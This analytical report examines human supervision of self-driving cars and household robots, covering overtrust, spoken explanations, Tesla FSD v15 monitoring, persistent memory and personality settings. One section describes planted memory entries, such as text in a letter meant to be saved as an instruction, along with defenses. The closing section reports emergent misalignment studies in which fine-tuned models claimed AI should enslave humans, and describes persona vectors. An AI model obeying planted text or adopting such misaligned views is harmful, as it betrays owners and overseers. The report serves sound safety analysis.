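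People in the self-driving car named Iris were calmer, judging by their heart rates and how startled they looked on video, and they blamed the car less. They did not report significantly more trust than people in the unnamed self-driving car. The researchers counted calmness as a sign of trust, but a calm driver may still be watching. Both groups looked away less than 3% of the time on a drive of about six minutes, which was probably too short to show whether a pleasant voice makes people watch less. In Behavioral Scientist's *Q&A with Nicholas Epley Part 2*, Epley explains that General Motors funded the work and that carmakers wanted to know whether people would hand over control at all, which is a different question from whether they would supervise the car.

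The best evidence of overtrust comes from a robot that did not converse. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues had a robot lead volunteers to a meeting room, then filled the corridor with artificial smoke. The robot pointed towards an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway the volunteers had entered through. All 26 people in the main experiment followed its directions, although half had seen it perform poorly minutes earlier.

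Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports that people followed the robot even after an experimenter had told them it was broken. It counts 42 volunteers across all the trials. Some followed the robot's directions to a dark room blocked by furniture. People questioned it only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* says the volunteers may also have felt no real danger, or followed out of politeness or to finish the experiment. Owners at home have no experimenter to please, so the 100% figure probably overstates how often they would follow a faulty robot.

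### What newer studies add

Language models may have made overtrust worse. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a systematic review of robots that use them, concludes that the models often increase overtrust and overreliance, partly because they can make false statements and reason inconsistently. The newer experiments only partly confirm the older findings.

The study most relevant to supervision used pictures instead of speech. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) put 48 drivers through six failures each in a simulator. Each time, the car failed to respond to a hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle, and gave no warning. Different groups of drivers saw boxes around the objects the car had detected, a green line showing its planned path, both, or neither. If the car missed a pedestrian, the box was missing or the line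 ran through the person.

The boxes improved drivers' awareness of the situation most, while the planned path increased their trust most. The displays appeared to improve takeovers by raising awareness. This fits Koo's finding that announcing an action is not enough, and the display people trust most may not be the one that helps them most. However, the study had four displays and separate day and night groups, so each combination had only about six drivers. The displays also showed the simulated car's mistakes accurately, which a spoken explanation from a language model may not do.

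People notice some false explanations. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people short videos of a self-driving car with scripted explanations. The driving was identical in each version of a scene, but the explanation was correct, gave the wrong reason, or got both the action and the reason wrong. Participants chose to rely on the car about 37% of the time with correct explanations, 24% with a wrong reason and 16% when both were wrong. Their confidence in the car's driving also fell, from 5.2 to 2.8 out of 10.

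This seems to contradict the evacuation study, in which people followed a robot they had just seen fail. The methods may explain the difference, since Kaufman's participants answered questions after a video, while Robinette's had to act under time pressure. Kaufman's participants also saw all three versions of each scene, which made the errors easier to spot. A driver hears only one explanation, once, and a wrong explanation is most dangerous when the driver has no reason to doubt it.

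Other recent studies also rely on stated opinions. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), people rated richer explanations as more complete. They also rated the robot as more dependable, but that difference was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. *Vision-Integrated LLMs for Autonomous Driving Assistance* (2025) measured trust with a questionnaire before and after participants read a model's answers about driving scenarios. Neither study shows whether people would stop a machine that is making a mistake.

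### Conversation as a distraction

Talking takes attention even when the driver's hands are free and her eyes are on the road. Monk, Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent*, measured this on public roads with 32 drivers and Google's voice assistant Gemini Live. Drivers responded to a repeated signal while they talked, and slow or missed responses indicated a higher mental load. Short exchanges and longer conversations with Gemini were about as demanding as a hands-free phone call, more demanding than following directions on a screen, and less demanding than a hard memory task. The load did not grow as conversations went on, and average glances away from the road stayed well under two seconds.

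The paper concludes that such assistants are safe to deploy. Google funded the study and employs two of its five authors, but other research also supports its conclusion. Although laboratory studies find that conversation slows reactions to hazards, recordings of everyday driving show no added crash risk from hands-free calls. Monk and colleagues suggest that drivers compensate by slowing down, leaving more distance or pausing the conversation when the road gets difficult.

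A driver supervising FSD has fewer ways to compensate for the distraction of talking, because the software sets the speed and following distance. She can stop talking, but only if she notices in time that the situation has become difficult. The reassuring crash data come largely from people who were driving manually, so they may not apply to her.

A spoken warning can also compete with the conversation. *Souffleur* (2026), which presents a small display for voice conversations on the move, cites a theory that two verbal tasks interfere with each other more than a verbal and a visual one. It also cites a simulator study in which people found a windscreen display showing only key words more usable than two richer designs. A sensible assistant would stop chatting when the car detects a hazard, give a two- or three-word warning and show the rest on the screen.

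### How closely Tesla watches the driver

Tesla uses a camera in the cabin to check whether the driver is paying attention. According to the release notes that Teslarati published, version 15 of FSD can monitor more drivers who wear hats or sunglasses than before, but its attention check is now less strict in the driving profiles that allow higher speeds.

The notes don't include a reason for the second change. A faster car travels further during each glance away from the road, so unless FSD is more reliable in the faster profiles, drivers who use those profiles need to watch at least as closely as other drivers.

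Elon Musk had already argued for looser monitoring at Tesla's shareholder meeting in November 2025, where he called the car "a little strict" about keeping eyes on the road. He said the company would look closely at its safety statistics and then let people text within a month or two, because that is what drivers really want to do. On 4 December, an X user asked whether drivers could text while using FSD version 14.2.1, and Musk answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes."

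In *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text*, Rogelberg (2025) reported that texting at the wheel was illegal in every American state except Montana. Tesla told drivers in its Model Y manual not to use handheld devices with Autopilot, the company's more basic driver-assistance system. Alexandra Mueller, a scientist at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, objected that partial automation does not free people to text, and said that the existing safety assessments no longer apply if drivers stop watching. Tesla did not respond to a request for comment.

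Mueller's argument also undermines the use of Tesla's safety statistics to justify texting. The collision figures for FSD come from cars whose drivers had to watch the road, so they leave out the crashes that drivers prevented. They cannot show how the software would perform with a driver looking at a phone. For each profile, an assessor should ask Tesla how long a driver can look away before the car reacts and how often drivers take over.

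### When explanations help

An explanation is more useful for supervision when it comes before the car acts, because the driver can prepare and still change what happens. If the assistant announces that the car is about to leave its lane because of roadworks, the driver can check the mirror and object. Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan found that explanations increase trust only when they come before the action, according to DBusiness' *Trust in autonomous cars increases when vehicles explain actions before executing*.

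Talking with a voice assistant can also make a bored driver feel less sleepy. In *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (Cockram, Yu and colleagues, 2025), 40 people rode round a closed track in a car that steered itself but could ask them to take over. Late in the monotonous part of the drive, 25 of them had a two-minute conversation with Zoe, an assistant based on GPT-4 that asked what they could see around them. Afterwards they reported feeling less sleepy than before the conversation, and less sleepy than the 15 who had ridden in silence. Some people found the idea distracting, and one worried that drivers would take their eyes off the road to look around.

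The session ended with a takeover, but the paper does not report how well people handled it. It cites an earlier simulator study in which drivers with a simple voice agent were 39% more likely to take over successfully. That agent played recorded messages, including hazard alerts, so the benefit may have come from the alerts rather than the conversation.

The case for speech is stronger for passengers who are not supervising. A blind passenger in a robotaxi cannot read on a screen that the car has stopped across the road from the entrance, and an anxious passenger may want to know why it has stopped. Neither has to catch the car's errors, so a calming voice does little harm as long as what it tells them is true. A driver who wrongly believes that the car can see through fog also benefits if the assistant corrects her before the trip. Makers should therefore keep explanations, but test separately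 how they affect people who have to intervene.

### A test with planted failures

An assessor can measure how voice and explanations affect drivers by introducing failures in a simulator, or on a closed track with a safety driver who can take control. For example, the car approaches a parked van at 50 kilometres an hour, and its software misses a pedestrian stepping out from behind the van. The car keeps its speed and gives no alarm. The assessor randomly assigns drivers to three groups that differ only in what they hear.

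| Group | What the driver hears as the car approaches |
|---|---|
| No explanation | Nothing |
| True explanation | "Parked van ahead, keeping speed" |
| Confident false explanation | "Pedestrian ahead, slowing down" |

The true explanation reports what the software has detected and what it will do, so an attentive driver can notice that it leaves out the pedestrian. The false explanation sounds better and gives the driver a reason to wait. Both should use the same voice and be about the same length. Drivers should also hear similar explanations during many correct manoeuvres, so that they don't learn to associate speech with trouble.

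The main result is the share of drivers in each group who brake or steer in time. Reaction time needs more care, because *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review, measures takeover time from the car's request to take over, and a silent failure produces no request. The assessor can instead measure from the moment the pedestrian first becomes visible. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) separates the times taken to look back at the road, to press a button and to take over consciously. This helps distinguish a driver who was not looking from one who looked but trusted the car.

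The assessor must keep drivers who never react in the results and count them as misses. If the average includes only drivers who took over, an explanation that stops the slowest drivers from reacting at all will appear to speed up reactions. The assessor should also count takeovers that happen while the car is driving correctly, because otherwise a voice that frightens people into constant braking would score well.

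Failures in the test have to be rare, because someone who has just seen one will watch closely for the next. A realistic session has a long uneventful drive and a single failure, which makes the test expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 30% in the share of drivers who take over, the assessor needs about 93 drivers in each of three groups, or roughly 280 in all. None of the experiments described here that recorded behaviour was that large.

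The same design works for a household robot. The owner asks for water, and the robot picks up a harmless bottle labelled as cleaning fluid. As it does so, its assistant says nothing, names the bottle correctly or says it is bringing the water. The assessor records whether, and how quickly, the owner stops the robot before it hands over the bottle.

### What fewer takeovers would cost

Let *F* be the number of failures per million trips that need a person's intervention, and *c* the share that people catch. The number of uncaught failures is

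*U* = *F*(1 − *c*)

If, purely for illustration, there were 100 such failures per million trips and drivers caught 50% of them, 50 would go uncaught. If a friendly voice reduced the share caught to 30%, 70 would go uncaught, an increase of 40%. Not every uncaught failure causes a crash, but avoiding one then depends on the safety monitor, other road users or luck.

The maker could offset this with a better controller. With drivers catching just 30% of failures, reducing failures from 100 to about 71 would bring the uncaught ones back to 50. If failures fell 25-fold, as Tesla claims for safety-critical cases in version 15, only 4 would remain and fewer than 3 would go uncaught. This is the best argument for relaxing supervision, but only if Tesla can substantiate the claim.

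The three groups also show how accurate explanations must be to do more good than harm. Suppose drivers catch 50% of failures in silence, 60% with a true explanation and 30% with a false one. If a share *q* of the explanations given during failures is false, drivers catch

*c* = 0.6(1 − *q*) + 0.3*q*

This equals 50% when *q* is one third. With more false explanations than that, the car would be safer if it gave none. The maker has to measure *q* during the failures that drivers need to catch, because false explanations are probably most common then. The perception fault that makes a car miss a pedestrian can also mislead the model that writes the explanation. A report that explanations are right 95% of the time in ordinary driving therefore doesn't show that the car meets this limit.

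## Controlling what the machine remembers

People who supervise a machine learn what to expect by watching it work. Persistent memory can change the machine's behaviour without a software update, so a car that slowed for a speed camera last week may pass it without slowing today. The owner stays in control of such changes only if she can find, correct and delete the memory entry that caused them. How easy that is depends on how the memory is stored.

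### Four forms of memory

Many assistants keep memories as ordinary text. The home-robot system in *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026) stores lasting facts, preferences and instructions in one set of text files and daily events in dated notes. For each request, the software searches these files and copies the relevant passages into the language model's input. The model can then use a stored preference to interpret a request like "put it where I like it". If the owner edits a passage, the change takes effect the next time the software retrieves it.

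A settings profile has fixed fields, such as a preferred driving style or a list of saved places. Other programs read the values directly, without a language model to interpret them. A map records where places and objects are and when the machine last detected them. A robot uses it to decide where to look.

Retraining, by contrast, leaves no entry to look up. The maker adjusts a network's parameters using recordings of what users did. The navigation model in Tesla's version 15, for example, learned from the whole fleet's route preferences, according to the release notes Teslarati published. Deleting a driver's trips later does not change the trained parameters.

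| Form | How it reaches behaviour | Can the owner read it? | Can she correct it? | Can she delete it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved text | Software copies passages into the model's input | Yes, if the maker shows the files | Yes, by editing | Yes, unless a summary holds a second copy |
| Profile of settings | Programs read the values directly | Yes, if there is a menu | Yes | Yes, by restoring the default |
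| Map of places and objects | The robot uses it to choose where to go | Yes, if the maker provides a view | Yes, by hand or with a fresh look | Yes, but the robot may record the object again |
| Retraining | The data change the network's parameters | No | Only by more training, with uncertain results | Reliably only by training again without the data |

An assessor can test deletion by giving the machine a harmless but unusual preference, such as parking beside a particular tree. She then deletes the preference and repeats the situation after a restart and again after an update. If the car still heads for the tree, a copy of the preference still exists somewhere.

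### Early experiments with remembered preferences

*TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to infer where a person wants things put. The user typed a few examples, such as yellow shirts and white socks in the drawer, and dark purple and black shirts in the closet. The model condensed these into a rule that light clothes go in the drawer and dark ones in the closet, then applied it to new objects.

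In 96 written scenarios, the model chose the right place for 91.2% of new objects when it first wrote a rule from examples of preferences. It scored 78.5% when it had the examples but wrote no rule, and 45.6% without any preferences. Rules written by people raised the score to 97.5%, so letting owners read and edit the rule would probably make such a robot more accurate as well as easier to control.

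A physical robot then put 85.0% of 240 objects in the right place. The model picked the correct container for every category the robot recognised, so the errors came from failing to locate, recognise or handle objects. The robot learned these preferences from examples the researchers supplied, not by living with anyone, and the researchers also programmed in the positions of the containers.

Talk2Drive, described in *LLM4AD* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2024), let people riding in a modified Lexus ask it to drive more conservatively or say that they were in a hurry. GPT-4, running on a remote server, turned each request into settings such as a target speed. The car saved the request, the settings and the driver's feedback as text in that driver's profile, and added this history to the model's input on later trips. If a driver had found an urgent journey a little too fast, the model could choose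 a lower speed next time.

Three drivers tested the memory in a car park and took over whenever they disliked the speed. With memory, their takeover rates fell from 0.14 to 0.07, from 0.23 to 0.08 and from 0.29 to 0.18, so the average halved.

The group's next system ran entirely in the car. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On-Board Vision-Language Models for Personalized Autonomous Vehicle Motion Control*, report takeover rates of 6.67% with memory, 24.44% without it and 44.44% with standard settings, again with three people. These rates would fit 3, 11 and 20 takeovers in 45 trips per condition, so a few more or fewer takeovers would have changed them noticeably.

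Both experiments used takeovers to measure how well the driving suited the person, not how safe it was. The lane-change results show that a car can please its driver more while leaving a smaller safety margin. The on-board system left an average of 2.15 seconds before a possible collision, compared with 2.44 seconds for the standard settings. The lower figure was still above the researchers' limit of 1.5 seconds, and the comparison covers the whole system, not just its memory.

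The on-board system also searches its memory by comparing the wording of requests. A preference for brisk driving that someone expressed on a dry afternoon can therefore be retrieved on a wet night. The model receives a description of the earlier scene and may adjust for the difference, but the search does not ensure that it will. Testers should make the same request in good and bad weather.

### Memory in newer robots

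Most vision-language-action models act on the current picture and lose track of anything that leaves it. *MemoryVLA* (2025) added a store of past scenes and outperformed two earlier models, including π0, on long physical tasks. *EvoMem-VLA* (Na, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) stored what had changed between scenes and reached 83.8% success across four tasks on physical robots.

In *MEM*, Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) gave one of Physical Intelligence's robot models two kinds of memory. The model keeps up to 54 seconds of recent video, which helps when the robot's arm hides an object. For longer tasks, it writes a running summary of what it has done, such as placing a plate in the cabinet and picking up a bowl. With both kinds of memory, the robot could keep track of a kitchen clean-up or a recipe for up to 15 minutes. Without memory, it did no better than chance at recalling which of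 four drawers held an object.

These models keep track of progress through a task, and most were not built to remember a person. Torne and colleagues leave memory lasting weeks, months or years to future work. In a product, long-term memory is therefore more likely to be stored in the assistant or planner, often as text.

Developers disagree about whether robot memory should be readable. *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses plain language, partly so that people can inspect the robot's progress and failures. *Dual-Source Latent Memory Weaving for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) instead stores learned numerical features, which an owner could wipe but could not search or correct item by item. Readable summaries can also be incomplete. MEM's leaves out failed attempts, so investigators need a separate log to find out, for example,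 that a robot whose summary reads "I placed three bowls in the cabinet" dropped one of them twice.

Researchers test whether personalised robots follow users' updated preferences. In one experiment in *CarryOn* (2026), a robot prepared sandwiches for people who revised their preferences in later conversations, and it got 20 of 24 steps right. With so few steps, the true success rate could be between about 63% and 95%. A mistake about whether someone likes mustard matters little, but a food allergy needs a fixed rule that does not depend on the robot recalling a conversation.

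Users may lose less than makers suggest when long-term memory is switched off. *M2HRI* (2026) found that long-term memory helped robots recall facts and made users feel that the robots knew their preferences. Without it the robots seemed impersonal, but they could still hold a coherent conversation. A maker can therefore offer a mode without personal memory for visitors, or for owners who don't want to be remembered.

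### What version 15 remembers

Before version 15 began to use parking history, Elon Musk had said that FSD would learn where and how people park at home and at work, and which way they face the car, according to the Chinese technology report *特斯拉正开发Grok语音控制FSD功能，未来可像与司机对话般指挥自动驾驶* (IT之家, 2026). In the same report, the owner who asked to direct a car to "that house" also wanted it to remember the spot for next time. A mistake in what the car remembers usually does little harm, because version 15 shows several parking options on its map and the driver can see where the car is heading.

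Version 15 can slow down when it detects a speed camera, and the driver can cancel the slowdown by pressing the accelerator or choosing a faster profile. After two cancellations at the same camera, the car saves the location and stops slowing there. The owner can undo this by removing the camera from a list in the service menu.

Suppose a driver cancels on a share *p* of passes, independently each time, and suppose the two cancellations need not be consecutive. Tesla's notes mention only two cancellations at the same camera, so this second assumption is a reading of the rule. The chance that the car has stopped slowing after *n* passes is

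*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

The two subtracted terms are the chances of no cancellation and of exactly one. For a driver who cancels 10% of the time, the chance of at least two cancellations in 20 passes is 1 − 0.122 − 0.270, or about 61%. After 60 passes it is about 99%. Someone who passes the camera once each working day would reach those probabilities after four and twelve weeks, even though she accepts the slowdown nine times in ten. If the two cancellations had to be consecutive, the probabilities would be about 16% and 42%.

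There is a reasonable case for Tesla's rule. The car may brake for a camera that no longer works, or slow down more than the traffic behind expects, and a driver who has objected twice will not want to object every day. The list of saved locations also lets owners see and reverse what the car has learned. But to use the list, a driver has to notice that the car has stopped doing something, which is much harder than noticing an unwanted action.

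A better rule would use the share of passes on which the driver cancels. Suppose the car stopped slowing only after the driver had cancelled on at least eight of the last ten passes. In any given ten passes, someone who cancels 10% of the time would have less than a one in two million chance of meeting that condition, while someone who cancels 90% of the time would have a 93% chance. The car could also ask before saving the location, and show a small mark on the screen whenever it passes a camera it now ignores.

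### Facts that go stale

A robot's memory can be accurate when it is stored and wrong a week later. In *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?*, Wang and Srivastava (2026) simulated ten households in which one resident fell ill for ten days and then recovered. The illness changed where objects were likely to be, so a glass was more likely to be on the bedside table than in the kitchen. The robot was not told about the illness and had to find objects by looking in up to three rooms.

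Some versions of the robot used a language model to revise written summaries of the home each night. A week after the recovery, these summaries still contained 426 notes placing objects in the rooms where they had been during the illness. None mentioned that anyone had been ill, so the robot could not tell from a note when it applied. In eight further runs, the researchers told the model the cause, but in seven of them a later update removed that explanation.

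Robots with only summaries looked in the right room first about 76% to 77% of the time. A simple list of the rooms where each object had been, most recent first, reached 82.1%. A language model that could read every past sighting reached 85.2%, and adding summaries made no measurable difference.

This seems to contradict TidyBot, where a written rule worked better than raw examples, but the tasks explain at least part of the difference. TidyBot had to place unfamiliar objects for someone whose preferences stayed the same, and a general rule helps with that. Wang and Srivastava's robot had to find familiar objects while the routine changed, so details that a summary leaves out became useful again. A household robot will face both situations, so its maker should keep the underlying observations as well as the rule, at least for a while.

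Expiry dates can clear out stale facts, but deleting old entries also removes information that may become useful again. In a longer run with three households, the illness came back. On the first day of its return, the simple list's accuracy fell by 31 percentage points, compared with 59 the first time, because the list still contained the rooms from the first illness. When the researchers deleted those sightings, the improvement disappeared. Three households are too few for a firm estimate, and the researchers claim only the direction of the effect, not its size.

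The robot should treat an expired entry as doubtful instead of deleting it. It can keep the entry as a suggestion and check before relying on it, by looking for an object or asking about a preference. Facts that protect someone, such as an allergy, should stay in force until an authorised person removes them.

### Whose preference it is

Households share cars and robots, so a machine can apply one person's preference to another. A robot may put a visitor's medicine where its owner keeps his, or a car may take a nervous driver home at the speed her son prefers. Tesla's version 15 notes describe the car, not the driver, as saving a speed-camera location. If Tesla does not keep a separate list for each driver, two drivers who each cancel the slowdown once could remove it for everyone who uses the car.

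Separate profiles are the standard remedy, and Talk2Drive already had them. In one *CarryOn* test, the system held profiles for two people with different homes and habits before one of them made a request. Assessors should run similar tests with voices that sound alike, and with one person speaking while another sits in the driver's seat.

Profiles work only if the machine can identify who is present. When it cannot do so reliably, it should use cautious defaults rather than the most likely profile. When several people are affected, the machine can apply the strictest of their limits. A robot that serves dinner to four people, for example, has to avoid every food that any of them is allergic to, whoever gave the order.

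### Limits that memory may not loosen

The speed-camera rule is one example of how small overrides can gradually make a machine less cautious. Suppose a car raises its remembered speed by 5% each time a driver says "a bit faster". Ten such remarks would raise it from 50 kilometres an hour to 81. The driver never asked for that speed and may hardly notice the change.

The remedy is to let memory choose only within limits that it cannot alter:

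*v* = min(*v*remembered, *v*legal, *v*monitor)

The car drives at the lowest of three speeds: the remembered preference, the legal limit and the safety monitor's limit. In the example, the legal limit is 50, so the car won't go faster however often the driver asks. If the monitor allows only 39 because a van blocks the view, the car slows to 39. If the driver prefers 30, the car follows that preference, because memory can always make it more cautious.

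Talk2Drive had a check that blocked target speeds above the road's limit before the car carried them out. A household robot needs the same protection, so that no remembered preference can raise a physical limit, such as a cap on water temperature.

A fixed limit does not catch every kind of drift, because a car can stay below the speed limit and still follow the vehicle ahead more closely each month. Makers can also have the car apply a request for more caution at once, but ask the user clearly and wait for an answer before making a lasting reduction in caution. An assessor can test this by replaying a year of small overrides in a simulator and comparing the car's speeds and following distances with those of a new car.

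### Entries from people who should not make them

A machine that learns from everything it hears and reads may save false information that someone has planted. A guest might claim that the owner lets him enter at any time, or a letter the robot reads might contain text meant to be saved as an instruction. A false entry can do harm long after it was planted, when nobody connects the robot's behaviour with the guest or the letter.

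*A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* limits what a false memory entry can affect. Stored text helps the planning model interpret a request, but it cannot directly change the robot's low-level control, and the robot still runs its own safety checks. This would stop a false entry from switching off obstacle avoidance, but the planner could still act on false information about who may come in, because opening a door for an expected guest is a physically normal action.

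The machine should record who supplied each memory, when and by what route. It can use text from letters, screens and visitors as information for the task at hand, but should not save it as a lasting instruction. Permissions should be kept in settings that only the owner can change, and she should confirm each change on her phone. The list of memories should show recent additions first, so that she can spot one she doesn't recognise.

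### Who hears it and who receives it

A robot or car can reveal a private fact by being helpful. A robot may remind its owner to take a medicine while her colleague is in the room, or a car may offer a passenger the driver's usual route to a clinic. These memories are accurate and useful, so the machine has to control where it uses them rather than correct them. It can mark health, money and relationships as private, send reminders about them to a phone, and stop mentioning personal memories aloud when it detects someone it does not recognize.

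Information also leaves the machine. When Grok first came to Tesla's cars in July 2025, *Elon Musk’s latest blending of business interests puts his Grok AI chatbot* (Mathews, 2025) compared what Tesla and xAI said about users' data. Tesla said that xAI would process conversations securely, and that conversations would be anonymous and not linked to individual vehicles. xAI's own policy allowed it to collect personal information and what users say or write, and to share data with service providers and "related companies". SpaceX has since bought xAI, so "related companies" may now include more firms.

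Mathews reports that, besides speech, the car collects camera video and data on location, speed, braking, collisions and the driver's use of the controls, and that Tesla has given such data to the authorities for investigations. Tesla lets customers download a copy of their data. It says that it uses vehicle data to train its self-driving models, but it did not specify which data it uses for which purpose. Neither company answered Mathews's questions.

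Albert Cahn, who directs the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, told Mathews that such data is very hard to make truly anonymous. Later features strengthen his point. IT之家 reported that by spring 2026 a driver could ask Grok to remind her to take her gym bag out of the boot when she got home. Removing the car's identification number from that conversation does little to make it anonymous if the conversation, or the navigation request before it, contains her address.

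A home robot sees even more, including medicines, visitors and who sleeps where. Briefly News' *Looks Like It Can Fight* (2026) relayed a social media post that advertised 1X's NEO as remembering conversations and adapting to its owner's habits. Several commenters feared surveillance. Their concern is reasonable because the advertised benefit depends on recording daily life, though their comments are not evidence of what 1X does with the data. With NEO, the concern also extends to remote operators who can see into the home.

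Wang and Srivastava's experiment shows that what makes a robot's memory useful can also make it intrusive. The memory that worked best kept every sighting, including the names of the residents in each room. It would need less than 75 kilobytes a day, or about 27 megabytes a year, so a maker has no technical reason to delete it. Anyone who obtained the file could work out when the house is empty and probably when someone is ill. Data protection law may limit how long a company can keep the file, but it is easier to protect if it never leaves the robot.

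Keeping memory on the machine is feasible for some tasks. Talk2Drive sent requests and driver histories to GPT-4 on a remote server. The next system that Cui and colleagues built ran in the car, where it recognised speech, stored each driver's memory and chose the settings. It needed less than 16 gigabytes of graphics memory and answered in about 1.6 seconds, comparable to the remote version. A maker that sends household memories to its servers should therefore have to explain which function requires this, who can read the memories there, and whether the owner can refuse and still use the machine.

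## Setting a personality and testing again when it changes

Makers use "personality" to mean both how an assistant talks and how a machine moves, but a cheerful voice and a habit of overtaking carry different risks. An assessor needs to know whether choosing a style of speech can change how the machine moves, or the reverse, and which earlier tests are still valid afterwards.

### Characters and driving profiles

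Tesla owners have been able to choose Grok's personality since July 2025, with options from Storyteller to Unhinged, according to EVXL's *Tesla Rolls Out Grok AI Integration in Vehicles with 2025.26 Software Update*. When Grok reached Europe in February 2026, owners could choose from five voices and from seven standard modes (including Assistant and Therapist), two for children and five for adults (including Sexy and Argumentative), according to ecomento's *Tesla führt KI-Begleiter Grok in seinen Elektroautos in Europa ein* (2026).

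Since Grok also handles navigation, a character designed for entertainment might change the car's route. WhichCar's *Tesla adds Grok AI chatbot to Model 3 and Model Y* noted that Tesla had not explained how it moderates the adult modes while someone is driving. An assessor should ask whether every mode can call the same functions.

Tesla sets driving style separately, through profiles that control how fast and how assertively the car drives. In version 14 of FSD, they ranged from Sloth to Mad Max. Version 15 changes how the car handles speed in each profile, according to release notes published by Teslarati. Tesla has not described any link between a profile and Grok's voice, though the profile names sound like characters.

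### How makers set a personality

The easiest way to set a personality is to write a system prompt, standing instructions that the software adds before every conversation. In *PACE* (2026), a humanoid robot called Ameca interviews its user about the character they want, and software compiles the answers into a system prompt. The prompt also shapes the robot's physical expressions, so even this method can affect more than what the robot says.

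Standing instructions often omit information that matters for safety. In *Why did My Robot Just Change Personality?*, Ashok, Babel and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten studies of robots that use language models. Nine defined the robot's identity in its instructions, but none described its body or the limits of its abilities. A robot whose instructions give it a confident character but don't state its limits may offer to carry something it cannot lift.

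A maker can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the desired character. The character is then stored in the network's parameters, where an assessor cannot read it.

Engineers often use a control parameter to set the style of movement. The driving model in *STAGE* (2026) takes a single number for style, and higher values make the simulated car drive faster and overtake. *PersonaDrive* (Srewa, Iddamsetty and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings instead. Fifteen people drove simulated routes conservatively, neutrally and aggressively, and the software stored each style in its own database. While driving, the model finds the two moments in the chosen database that are most similar to the current one and uses them as examples. To change the style, the model searches a different database, and an assessor can examine the recordings in it.

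Elon Musk rejects two of these methods. On 21 November 2026 he wrote that having a system prompt is "silly" because default behaviour should be sensible, and compared fine-tuning to "getting a haircut with a chainsaw". He wants good behaviour built into the main training and claimed that Tesla's AI already works this way, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 gets release date from Elon Musk* (2026).

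He has a point about defaults, because a model can fail to follow its instructions and should behave safely without them. But standing instructions are the one part of a personality that an assessor can read and compare between versions. If a maker removes them, the assessor has to rely on tests of behaviour. A product with a dozen selectable characters also needs a way to tell the model which one to use.

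### Can a way of talking change a way of moving?

If the assistant and the controller are separate programs, personality can affect movement only through the function calls between them. An assessor can test each personality with the same spoken commands and compare the resulting calls. If the Assistant and Argumentative personalities produce the same calls, the choice between them has not changed what the controller has to do.

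In a single network, the description of a character passes through the same layers that produce the movement, so text can have a large effect if the developers trained the network to respond to it. Another system called *PersonaDrive* (2026) uses written personas that differ in urgency and comfort. Across about 1,800 merging scenes, the rate of lane changes was 0.94 with the most urgent persona and 0.17 with the most comfortable one. Reaction times in evasive scenes ranged from 0.82 to 1.62 seconds. The paper reports that safety scores held up, but a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 11 metres in the 0.8 seconds between the fastest and slowest reactions.

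The effect is weaker without such training. When Srewa and colleagues named a driving style in the prompt of SimLingo, an existing driving model, its average speed was only 6.2% higher with the aggressive style than with the conservative one. The difference was 19.8% with their own method. Even 6.2% would matter if it came from a setting that the owner thought affected only the voice, because a car going that much faster needs about 13% more distance to brake.

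The words in a robot's reasoning trace can also change its movements. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) swapped the names of objects in a robot model's trace and found that the movements changed, mostly in tasks where language alone determined the goal. A personality that changes how the robot describes a scene could have a similar effect, though the experiment did not test this.

Personality influences a robot's behavior most directly when it is built into the planner. In *PEPA*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) described each of five personalities for a robot dog in three sentences. A language model turned each description into goals and scores for preferred actions, and a smaller model on the robot chose what to do. They gave each personality the same order ten times, to explore on a low battery. The Playful and Curious versions explored eight times and the Working version six.

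The Lazy version appears to have explored all ten times, although the paper says it consistently saved energy. A personality's name is therefore a poor guide to what the machine will do. The test also shows that a personality can determine whether a robot obeys an order, so an owner who picks one for its charm may be changing how much control she has over the robot.

### Narrow training can change character broadly

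Fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can change its behaviour elsewhere. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it answered ordinary programming requests with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to 20% of a selected set of harmless questions unrelated to programming, in some cases claiming that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no harmful answers to these questions. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate after training was about 50%.

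The researchers call this emergent misalignment. It did not appear when they trained models on secure code, or on the same insecure code with requests that explicitly asked for insecure code. They therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than their content. Other researchers have produced the effect with narrow training data on health, law and car maintenance.

Persona vectors, a method that Anthropic researchers and colleagues introduced in 2025, offer a way to detect such changes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook by Nathan Lambert, explains how they work. Software starts with a description of a trait, such as cruelty, and generates answers with and without it. It records the model's activations, the numbers inside the network while it writes, and subtracts one average from the other:

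*v* = mean(*h* with the trait) − mean(*h* without it)

Engineers can measure how far a model's activations *h* lie in the direction of the persona vector *v* before and after an update. They can also change the trait that *v* represents while the model runs, by replacing *h* with *h* + α*v*. A negative α suppresses the trait.

One vector may not catch every fault. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) extracted a direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, which made the second model more misaligned. Across 822 questions, they also found that misbehaviour weakened with distance from the training data (average correlation −0.73). Rewriting the same training material in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average.

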